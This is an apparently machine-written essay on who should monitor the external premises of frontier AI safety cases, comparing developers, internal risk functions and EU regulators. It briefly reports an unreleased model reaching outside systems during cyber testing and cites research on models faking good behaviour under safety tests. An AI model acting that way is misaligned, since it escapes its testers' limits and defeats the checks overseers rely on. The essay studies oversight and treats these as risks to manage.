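# Who should monitor the external premises of AI safety cases

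## Safety cases, their external premises and the work of monitoring them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades. In the last few years, AI developers and government researchers have adopted the idea for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because a company that wants to train or release such a model should be able to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

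Some of the facts in that explanation concern what the model can do and what its safeguards prevent. Others concern the world around it, such as how many people would try to misuse it, what they could achieve without it, and how well their targets are protected. These outside facts can change after the model's release even if the model does not. Someone then has to notice the change and reopen the safety case, and it is an open question who that should be.

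### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the engineering definition it quotes, a safety case must argue that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The operating environment matters for monitoring because an argument that holds in one environment may fail in another.

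*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of an AI safety case. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, giving the developer a specific claim to defend. In the paper's example, the developer must keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The arguments break that claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smaller claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds: the model version, who has access to it, how long the case stays valid, and what the developer has assumed.

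Normally the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults in it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, relies on the result. In the nuclear and rail industries, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. The practice is newer in frontier AI. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a 2025 paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues judged that safety cases were most useful for decisions inside companies. They conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct one, since researchers did not know, for instance, how far to trust tests of a model's capabilities. Monitoring can keep a safety case up to date, but it cannot fix an argument that was weak from the start.

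Feakins and colleagues object that most work on frontier AI treats the safety case as a justification for the moment of release, whereas engineers in other industries begin the case with the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The objection is fair to much of the literature, but in their 2024 paper Buhl and colleagues asked developers to keep updating the case after release, to track indicators that bear on its claims, and to name in advance the conditions that would force a revision. One such condition in their sample case concerns the ways users get more performance from a finished model, such as better prompting. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in these methods, and the developer must write a new case once actual progress has used up that allowance.

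Outside reviewers have found the same gap. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four person-months reviewing the case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They advise reviewers to ask for a model of the environment in which the system will operate and a justification of how long the case remains valid. They also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

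### External premises

An external premise is a statement about the world outside the system and its developer that must be true for a safety case to hold. One example is "Only a few hundred people a year would attempt this", since the developer cannot control what the public does and mostly cannot observe it. "The model refuses requests of this type" is not an external premise, because the developer can test it in its own laboratory and retrain the model if it fails.

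Roughly, a premise is external if it could become false without any change to the model, its safeguards or the company's procedures. Some premises are only partly external. For example, a novice's chance of success with an AI assistant's help depends on the assistant, but also on the novice and the defences they face.

Recent work on risk starts from the same idea. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences. Risk therefore depends on the conditions of deployment as well as on the model, and may change as those conditions change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls for the person who decides on a deployment to have an explicit description of the system and its environment.

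Doubt about one premise can substantially lower confidence in the argument that depends on it. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-component fragment of a case about cyber misuse and asked how sure one must be of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. The answer was 99.3%, because seven factors of 0.993 multiply to about 0.95. If outside news then cut confidence in one component to 90% and left the other six unchanged, confidence in the whole would drop to about 86%. This arithmetic assumes that the argument needs every component and that each fails independently, so a case with several separate lines of support would suffer less. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also conjecture that developers will find such high confidence very hard to reach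 for claims about uncertain future events, and many external premises are claims of this kind.

### An example: safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer therefore bases its argument on the safeguards, since it cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not add risk above a threshold T. The developer may measure this risk in expected deaths a year, financial damage or some other form of harm.

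To support the claim, the developer estimates the risk in a world with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk in a world without it. Clymer and colleagues call the difference "uplift". With slightly simplified symbols, it is

added risk = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here t is the time a person puts into an attempt, p₁(t) is the chance of success with the assistant after that much time, and p₀(t) is the chance without it. The function f(t) describes how common it is for people to spend each amount of time. The integral is therefore the average gain in the chance of success per attempt. Multiplying it by a, the number of attempts a year, and by D, the damage a successful attempt does, gives a yearly risk.

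Only p₁ draws on tests of the model and its safeguards. The other four inputs describe the outside world, and the developer gets them by asking experts on the threat. The definitions also contain premises about people. A "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an "attempt" counts only once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but reply that a developer can choose conservative values. That defence is reasonable on the day of release, but it is weaker two years later if the value that looked conservative has become an ordinary one.

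In the specimen case, the developer also promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a real developer conservatively expects to need. Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly people in the outside world could cause harm. In the paper's illustrative simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether, and risk takes about three months to cross the threshold because people need a long time to complete their attempts. If the harm took only a few days to bring about, a month would be far too slow. The simulation also assumes that the sudden loss of safeguards would not change the rate of attempts.

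The month begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so it never begins if nobody is monitoring the relevant part of the world. The developer in the specimen case has a standing team that tests its safeguards throughout the deployment. But its estimates of the number of attempts, the time people will spend and the damage they would do rest on expert assessment, and none of its three procedural policies sets a date for repeating that assessment. Clymer and colleagues do say in their conclusion that threat environments shift and that developers must revisit their assumptions.

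### How a case can fail while the model stays the same

In a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Their average chance of success is 0.10% without the assistant and 0.15% with it. The developer has committed to keeping the number of expected successes its assistant adds to no more than 0.15 a year. For simplicity, this limit counts successes and ignores how much damage each one does.

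| Invented figures | At release | After attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 400 |
| Expected successes a year without the assistant | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Expected successes a year with the assistant | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Added by the assistant | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At release the assistant adds 0.10 expected successes a year, and the safety case holds. If attempts double, it adds 0.20 and the case fails, even though the model and its safeguards have not changed. A developer that repeated all its laboratory tests would get the same results and could wrongly conclude that the case still held. The case fails at 300 attempts, a 50% rise, so a monitor would want to know about the trend well before attempts double.

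The 0.10 in this example is a marginal risk, meaning the risk that a system adds compared with a stated situation without it. Papers differ in the situation they choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk where nobody uses large language models, the type of AI behind today's chat assistants. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI or get no benefit from it, and marginal risk is what is added when all of them use it fully. Clymer and colleagues remove only the one assistant. People dispute which comparison is right, but in each case the baseline is itself an estimate about the outside world, so every claim about marginal risk depends on at least one external premise. *A Methodology* relies heavily on historical frequencies and past incidents for its baseline,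 and such figures go out of date. Its method also has no baseline in the same sense for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, since that danger does not exist without the AI.

### Four kinds of external premise

It helps to sort external premises by what they are about: attackers, defenders, other available models, and scientific knowledge or test methods.

Premises about attackers cover how many there are, what they want, and how much skill, money and patience they have. In the specimen case, these include the number of attempts and the time spent on each. Near the end of the argument, the developer supports its claim that the safeguards will stay in place with a less obvious premise, that no outside actor seems both motivated and able to remove them. This judgement about other people's intentions could go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Cyber risk models contain the same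 kind of premise in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* pairs a class of attacker with a type of target and a method of attack in each scenario, and an estimate can become outdated if real attackers change their targets or methods.

Defenders affect both how much damage a successful attack does and how likely an attack is to succeed. Clymer and colleagues discuss measures that make society more resilient, such as hardening critical infrastructure or using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities quickly. In their formula, such measures lower D or the success probabilities. A developer might reasonably take credit for these defences in its safety case, but it would then depend on them. If a hospital network stops installing security updates, a premise of the safety case weakens, and the developer may well not hear of it.

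The capabilities of other available models matter to a safety case because they affect what a person could do without the model under assessment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that evaluators compare a new model with other available models and with what a search engine turns up. It also warns that if each new model only has to be not much worse than existing ones, the total risk from AI could grow exponentially. A company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can effectively recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. The premise that "no comparable model is freely available" can therefore become permanently false in an afternoon.

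Scientific knowledge and test methods are easy to overlook as external premises because they seem to belong to the evidence. If a researcher finds a way to get much better performance out of existing models, every earlier test result will understate what those models can do, even though the tests were sound by the standards of their day. The 2024 sample case includes an allowance for better prompting to cover this situation. In the specimen case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer similarly assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. The developer supports this partly by citing a 2024 study as evidence that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A later study could remove that support for many safety cases at once.

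### Five tasks

"Monitoring" sounds like one activity. For external premises it consists of five, and one party need not do them all:

1. listing the premises on which the case depends;
2. observing the part of the world that each premise describes;
3. judging whether a change matters to the argument;
4. ordering a reassessment;
5. revising the case and answering for the result.

The first task produces an assumption register, a list of a safety case's premises that gives each one an owner, a sign to watch and a review date. An entry for the invented example might read: "No more than 300 attempts a year. Owner: the threat intelligence team. Sign: prosecutions, reports from victims, and accounts closed for suspicious use. Review: every three months." The entry could also include a trigger, a condition set in advance that requires a reassessment when it is met. The developer might set the trigger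 at an estimated 250 attempts, below the limit of 300, because nobody can count attempts exactly and responding takes time.

Lists like this are common in other fields. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, requires each chapter of a project safety case to detail its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats. The safety case procedure of the UK's defence ministry, the MOD, has a separate step for reviewing and approving assumptions, and the engineering safety handbook *iESM Volume 2 Issue 1.4* lists "managing assumptions" alongside maintaining the hazard log. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives its inspectors guidance on who owns a safety case, how the owner should maintain it, and what to expect from periodic reviews. This is harder to do for AI, where a premise may fail within months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists some of the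 practical obstacles: operational data arrives faster than people can absorb it, updating an argument automatically is computationally complex, and there are no common standards for doing either.

Each task has different requirements. Observing a premise requires access to evidence about it. A police unit could notice that prosecutions for a certain crime have doubled without knowing about the safety case that this undermines. Judging whether the increase matters requires knowing the argument and its threshold, because a rise from 200 attempts to 250 would not undermine the invented case, but a rise to 400 would. Ordering a reassessment requires authority over the developer, or at least within it. Revising the case requires knowledge of the model, and whoever answers for the revised case must accept blame if it is wrong.

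The drawback of splitting the work is that each party must then share what it knows. An outsider can hardly monitor a premise that the developer has not disclosed. Barrett and colleagues found in 2026 that companies that build products on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, but that the developers do not currently make them available.

There are three main candidates for monitoring external premises. The developer could monitor the premises of its own safety cases, since it wrote the cases and can respond directly by changing the system. A regulator could require developers to keep their cases current and check that they do, much as companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already justify their models' risks to the European Commission's AI Office. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could publish a shared baseline describing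 capabilities, threats and defences, on which many safety cases could rely.

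## The case for developers monitoring their own premises

In other safety-critical industries, the company that operates a system normally owns its safety case. A nuclear operator may hire consultants to write the document, but the operator must understand the argument, keep it up to date and answer for it, because it runs the plant every day and can shut it down. Feakins and colleagues recommend that an AI safety case run from design to retirement. Such a case also needs an owner who is present throughout, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

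Other documents give developers the same role. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks companies that provide the most advanced models to assess the models' risks continuously, before and after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) favours having developers argue that their systems are safe and third parties decide whether the arguments are adequate.

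The comparison with a nuclear operator fits best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, other people operate the model, and the developer is more like a manufacturer that has sold its product.

### What the developer can see

A developer that wrote the argument knows which premises matter most and how they combine. In the invented case from the previous section, 200 people a year attempt an attack, the assistant raises their average chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, and the limit is 0.15 added successes a year. Suppose attempts rise to 240, still below the trigger of 250, and a new prompting method raises the gain to 0.065 points. The first change alone would bring added successes to 0.12 a year, and the second alone would bring them to 0.13. Together they bring the total to about 0.156, which exceeds the limit, so the case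 fails. A police unit that counts prosecutions and a laboratory that studies prompting would each see only a moderate change. Finding the failure requires putting both figures into the same formula, which the developer already has.

The developer of a hosted model has evidence about attackers that nobody else has. It sees suspicious requests, the accounts it closes and attempts to get round its safeguards. Many of these are near misses, which never reach a court or a newspaper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Anthropic uses threat intelligence and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, to judge how easily people could get past its safeguards.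 These sources show little about attackers who use a different model or none at all. A developer's logs are therefore better evidence of a trend in the misuse of its own product than of the total number of attempts worldwide.

The developer is also well placed to judge other companies' models. It can run the tests from its own safety case on a rival's released model and compare the results, and it already has a commercial reason to study its rivals. However, it cannot see their unreleased models and knows only part of what they do to prevent misuse. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the relevant conditions apply.

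New scientific knowledge often comes from the developers themselves. Their researchers look for ways to get better performance out of models, so they may well know about a new method before anyone publishes it. They can then repeat the old tests with the new method, because they have both the tests and the model. OpenAI already treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it.

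The case for developers monitoring their own premises is weakest for premises about defenders, because a developer has no special insight into defenders' work. But it does know how much its safety case relies on that work. If it becomes unsure of a defence, it can stop relying on it and strengthen its own safeguards instead. An outside monitor might have better information about the defence, but it could not change the safety case or the developer's safeguards.

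A developer can also choose premises that need less monitoring. One of OpenAI's thresholds for chemical and biological risk depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons similarly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A baseline fixed in the past does not move when a rival releases a new model, so nobody has to monitor it. However, the company is then measuring its model against outdated conditions, and the number of attackers and the state of defences keep changing whatever the baseline.

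### Speed and blame

A developer that finds a failed premise can often respond the same day, by restricting access, tightening a filter or withdrawing a hosted model. An outsider would first have to contact the company and persuade it or order it to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model reached outside systems while OpenAI was testing its cyber abilities, and that the company responded with stricter limits on network connections and permissions in its research environment. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The episode is evidence that a developer can act on a problem, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer would notice a change elsewhere, because this problem arose in OpenAI's own testing.

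Making the developer responsible for every premise also makes it harder to pass the blame. If a regulator supplied the estimate of attempts and an institute supplied the account of defences, a developer whose case failed could say it had relied on official figures, and the regulator could reply that the developer should have checked them. A developer responsible for every premise has no such excuse and has a reason to buy better information where its own is poor.

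This argument assumes that blame has consequences. A company may have commercial motives to delay an unwelcome reassessment, and it is blamed only after the harm has occurred. Responsibility can also become unclear as easily within a large company as between two organisations. The case for developer ownership therefore depends on the quality of the company's internal arrangements.

### Organising the work inside a company

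Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice describes such arrangements. A signatory must define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them across the levels of its organisation in whatever way suits its structure. The Code also sets out a standard arrangement. A company that follows it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, can presume that it has fulfilled the measure. The last column of this table shows how a company might apply each responsibility to external premises.

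| Responsibility | Who holds it in the standard arrangement | Possible work on external premises |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body | Asks which premises have weakened and what management did about them |
| Ownership | Executives who run the core business, such as the head of research or the head of product, and managers under them | Answer for the premises and change the model or its safeguards when one fails |
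| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Keeps the assumption register, watches the signs and carries out reassessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Checks that reviews took place and that triggers worked, and reports to the board |

Under the standard arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for core activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A company could organise itself differently, but it would then have to show in some other way that its division of responsibilities was clear and suitable. Under the lighter version for smaller companies, at least one member of the executive management supports and monitors the risk processes, and that person is not expressly barred from also running research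 or product development.

The separation is especially useful for external premises. Suppose a head of product learns, a week before a release, that attempts have doubled. Acting on the news would mean delaying her own project. A chief risk officer has no project to delay, although he works for the same chief executive and probably owns shares in the same company.

Banks and many other large companies use a similar scheme, the "three lines" model. The first line is the managers who run the business and take its risks. The second is specialists who advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board independently of management. The Code's ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance correspond closely to these lines, with the board's oversight above them.

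In the usual form of the model, the business assesses its own risks and the second line challenges the assessment. The Code's standard arrangement instead has the monitoring executive conduct the risk assessments. This keeps the assessment away from the people who want to ship the product, but it leaves the assurance function as the main internal check on the assessment. If the risk officer wrongly decides that a doubling of attempts does not matter, an auditor who checks only whether the quarterly review took place will not discover the mistake.

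An officer needs resources to monitor external premises, and Measure 8.2 says a signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. For external premises, these might mean analysts who understand criminal groups, money to repeat an expert survey, access to the company's usage data, and enough computing power to run the safety case's tests on a rival's model. Access to information could be the hardest to arrange, because the product team may hold the usage data while the safety team holds the argument, so neither could tell on its own whether a premise had failed.

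Research offers companies limited guidance on how to do this monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems across stages of risk management and who is best placed to address them, including developers. It leaves out the monitoring and review stage to keep the project manageable, although it notes that most risk management standards include that stage.

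### What companies had promised by late 2025

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published in December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks as they stood in October 2025. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

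The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion directly concerns external premises, namely whether a company monitors changes in outside risk levels, such as the abilities of attackers or the falling cost of getting dangerous performance out of a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Meta received 25% for acknowledging that lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because its framework refers to "model independent information". However, the example that Stelling and colleagues quote is the company's own progress in speeding up machine learning research, which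 is hardly external information.

Google DeepMind was also vague about who would act on such information, and when. Its framework allowed for updates to safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release made them necessary, but it contained no commitment to stress-test the safeguards periodically. It assigned the review of framework updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the assessors could not tell whether these bodies only advise or have power over the outcome.

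Few companies had a process for finding new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on this criterion, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Cohere promised continuous monitoring, but mostly for security vulnerabilities. Meta came closest to a general scan for unfamiliar dangers. It described periodic exercises and workshops to think through new threats, but did not say how often it would hold them. It also scored 75% for its plans to add newly found risks to its assessments. However, its process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, and a model could do a lot of harm before reaching that point.

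The frameworks also lacked much of the internal structure that the Code describes. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and none had an established central function to coordinate risk management. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. That is still a fair question, because under the current policy the officer both oversees how the rules are implemented and approves decisions to deploy models.

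These scores measure written commitments, so a company with an excellent threat intelligence team could score badly by not mentioning it, and a company could earn points for a promise it later breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of those results. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, helped G42 write its framework. Even so, the low scores weaken the case for relying on developers, because an outsider cannot hold a company to monitoring it has never promised to do.

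At least two of the twelve companies, the two that scored highest, have since changed their published rules. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and, according to eWeek, said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

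Version 3 of Anthropic's policy introduced the Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of the company's models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. The same version dropped the promise of a fixed level of safety regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in July 2026.

The company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

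Each report must reassess how Anthropic's models could cause catastrophic harm and what risk remains after safeguards, so the people writing it should notice if attackers have become more capable. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that one of its models in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Changes in attackers, defences or rival models do not trigger this requirement.

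A report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before its publication, and the next report may follow six months later. If an important premise failed just after the date a report describes, Anthropic could keep to its timetable and publish nothing about the failure for about seven months. Its staff might know about the failure within hours, however, and the company could act sooner.

More frequent reports would also have drawbacks. In 2024, Anthropic began allowing six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, to build up before a new comprehensive assessment. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a good reason not to rewrite a whole safety case every month, but a weaker reason not to check a short list of outside signs that often, since checking takes far less work.

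Anthropic has to compare itself with competitors in a report only if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up if it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard at a cost it could match. This promise does respond to developments outside the company, but it does not cover bad news about threats.

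Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency of Risk Reports but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

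OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of that approach to the requirements of Californian law and the EU Code. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and remaining risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Stelling and colleagues found that under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the leaders could also decide without the group, and the board of directors could reverse the leaders' decision.

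Under the newer framework, OpenAI uses outside research, market analyses and expert advice when it assesses a model. It records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This record could start an assumption register, but the framework does not require an owner, a sign to watch for or a review date for each condition.

OpenAI also assesses the framework itself at least once every 12 months. This assessment clearly covers outside changes, because its factors include new laws, advances in frontier models, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The legal department decides which factors to consider and oversees any update. Material changes go to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance with the Code.

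The provisions for individual models are weaker on this point. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. The Code has a similar exemption. So the six-monthly check would not lead to a new report if the only change was that an external premise had failed.

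OpenAI would then have to rely on its more general promise, for models under the EU AI Act, to update a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. Its examples of such grounds are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses within OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The list is illustrative, so a sharp rise in the number of attackers could also qualify. But someone at OpenAI would have to notice the rise and connect it to the report, and the framework does not assign anyone to do this.

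## The case for regulators requiring and checking the updates

A regulator could require every developer to assign someone to notice outside changes and work out which of its safety cases they affect. It could then check that this work is done and punish developers that ignore the findings. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction, and its rules are detailed enough that we can trace what they would require when a premise fails.

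### What a regulator can add

A regulator that receives safety cases from several companies can compare them. Suppose three companies assess the same kind of attack, and two assume 200 attempts a year while the third assumes 900. In the invented case from the earlier sections, 900 attempts would mean 0.45 added successes a year, three times the limit of 0.15. Each company may find its own figure sensible, and only someone who reads all three reports would see the disagreement. The regulator could then ask the companies to explain the difference, which may be harmless. Perhaps the third company counts attempts that last a day, while the others count only those that last two weeks.

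A government may also hold threat information that it cannot share widely. If an intelligence agency learns that a well-funded group is recruiting biologists, it might tell a regulator whose staff have security clearance, but not several competing developers. The regulator could then require all of them to assume more capable attackers. Developers would have to defend an argument that includes an assumption they could not check, which is awkward but probably better than relying on one the government knows is wrong. This advantage belongs mainly to national regulators. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the AI Office depends on what their governments choose to share.

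Regulators could also set a common standard. Without one, a company that reassesses its case at 250 attempts competes with a company that waits for 500. The EU has only partly standardized the process. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice, each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same procedure and still tolerate very different levels of risk.

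Finally, a regulator can compel an update that costs the developer money. A reassessment may take specialists weeks and end with the company restricting a profitable product. A company that does this alone bears the cost while its rivals keep selling. If a regulator orders all of them to reassess because of the same outside change, complying puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage.

### Watching the world or checking the developers

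A regulator could monitor the external premises itself. It would employ analysts to estimate the number of attackers, test newly released models and follow research, and it would tell developers when a premise had failed. Alternatively, it could require developers to do the monitoring. It would then read their lists of premises, ask for the evidence, repeat a sample of the estimates and penalise neglect.

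If a regulator monitors external conditions itself, companies do not each have to repeat the same research, but the regulator needs many expert staff, and one wrong estimate could spread to every safety case. Checking developers' updates is cheaper and leaves developers responsible for their own arguments. However, a regulator that knows nothing about attackers will not recognise an estimate that is three years out of date, so it must also do some monitoring to check updates well.

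The EU system mostly checks developers. When the Code came out in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter doubted that the AI Office could do much more. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the office to scan the frontier of AI development, and that its staff were exceptional but few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They called for a foresight unit and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces their statement with its online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

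The office has since done some monitoring itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). These efforts are relevant to premises about other models and about scientific knowledge. Regulators would learn much less from them about how many people are planning attacks or how well hospitals protect their networks.

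### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

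Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate risk matters most for external premises. It covers risks that may stem from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it, as well as the sources of those risks. The risk from using a model depends partly on attackers and defenders, so a provider can hardly meet this duty with an assessment that ignores them. But Article 55 does not set a date for repeating the assessment or list the outside changes that should prompt a new one.

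The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. The European Commission publishes the official text in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and confirms there that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The part on systemic risk is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in April 2026. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 but can show compliance another way, so the measures described below do not bind it.

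A regulator can check companies more closely when there are fewer of them. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the computation threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. A small team could plausibly compare the attack estimates of a dozen companies, but it would struggle with hundreds of models.

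### What signatories must look for

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information", which is information that helps in assessing the risks of more than one model. The Code suggests eight methods, some of which fit the external premises well. Market analyses can cover the capabilities of other models, incident reviews and expert interviews can cover attackers, and literature reviews can cover new scientific knowledge. None of the eight deals specifically with defenders, although an expert panel could discuss them. Signatories decide how broad and deep the search should be for each risk.

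Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model is on the market. This monitoring must help the company judge whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether its Model Report, the document that justifies the model's risks to the AI Office, needs an update. The required content is narrower than these broad aims and consists of information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are roughly what its setting allows it to do, such as by giving it access to tools. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, searching known malware for signs of the model's use, and recording incidents that follow when people break its rules.

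An attack carried out with the model would count as one of its effects, but a fall in hospital security or a rise in attacks using a rival's model would not. A company could therefore monitor its own model carefully under Measure 3.5 and still miss a change in an external premise.

The Measure 3.1 search might catch such a change, but possibly too late. Under Measure 1.2, signatories continuously run light evaluations, monitor models on the market and take account of serious incidents. The broader search for model-independent information is part of the full risk assessment, which signatories carry out before a model goes on the market and again when there are grounds to update the Model Report. So once a model is on the market, the search most likely to reveal an outside change may take place only after something else has prompted a reassessment.

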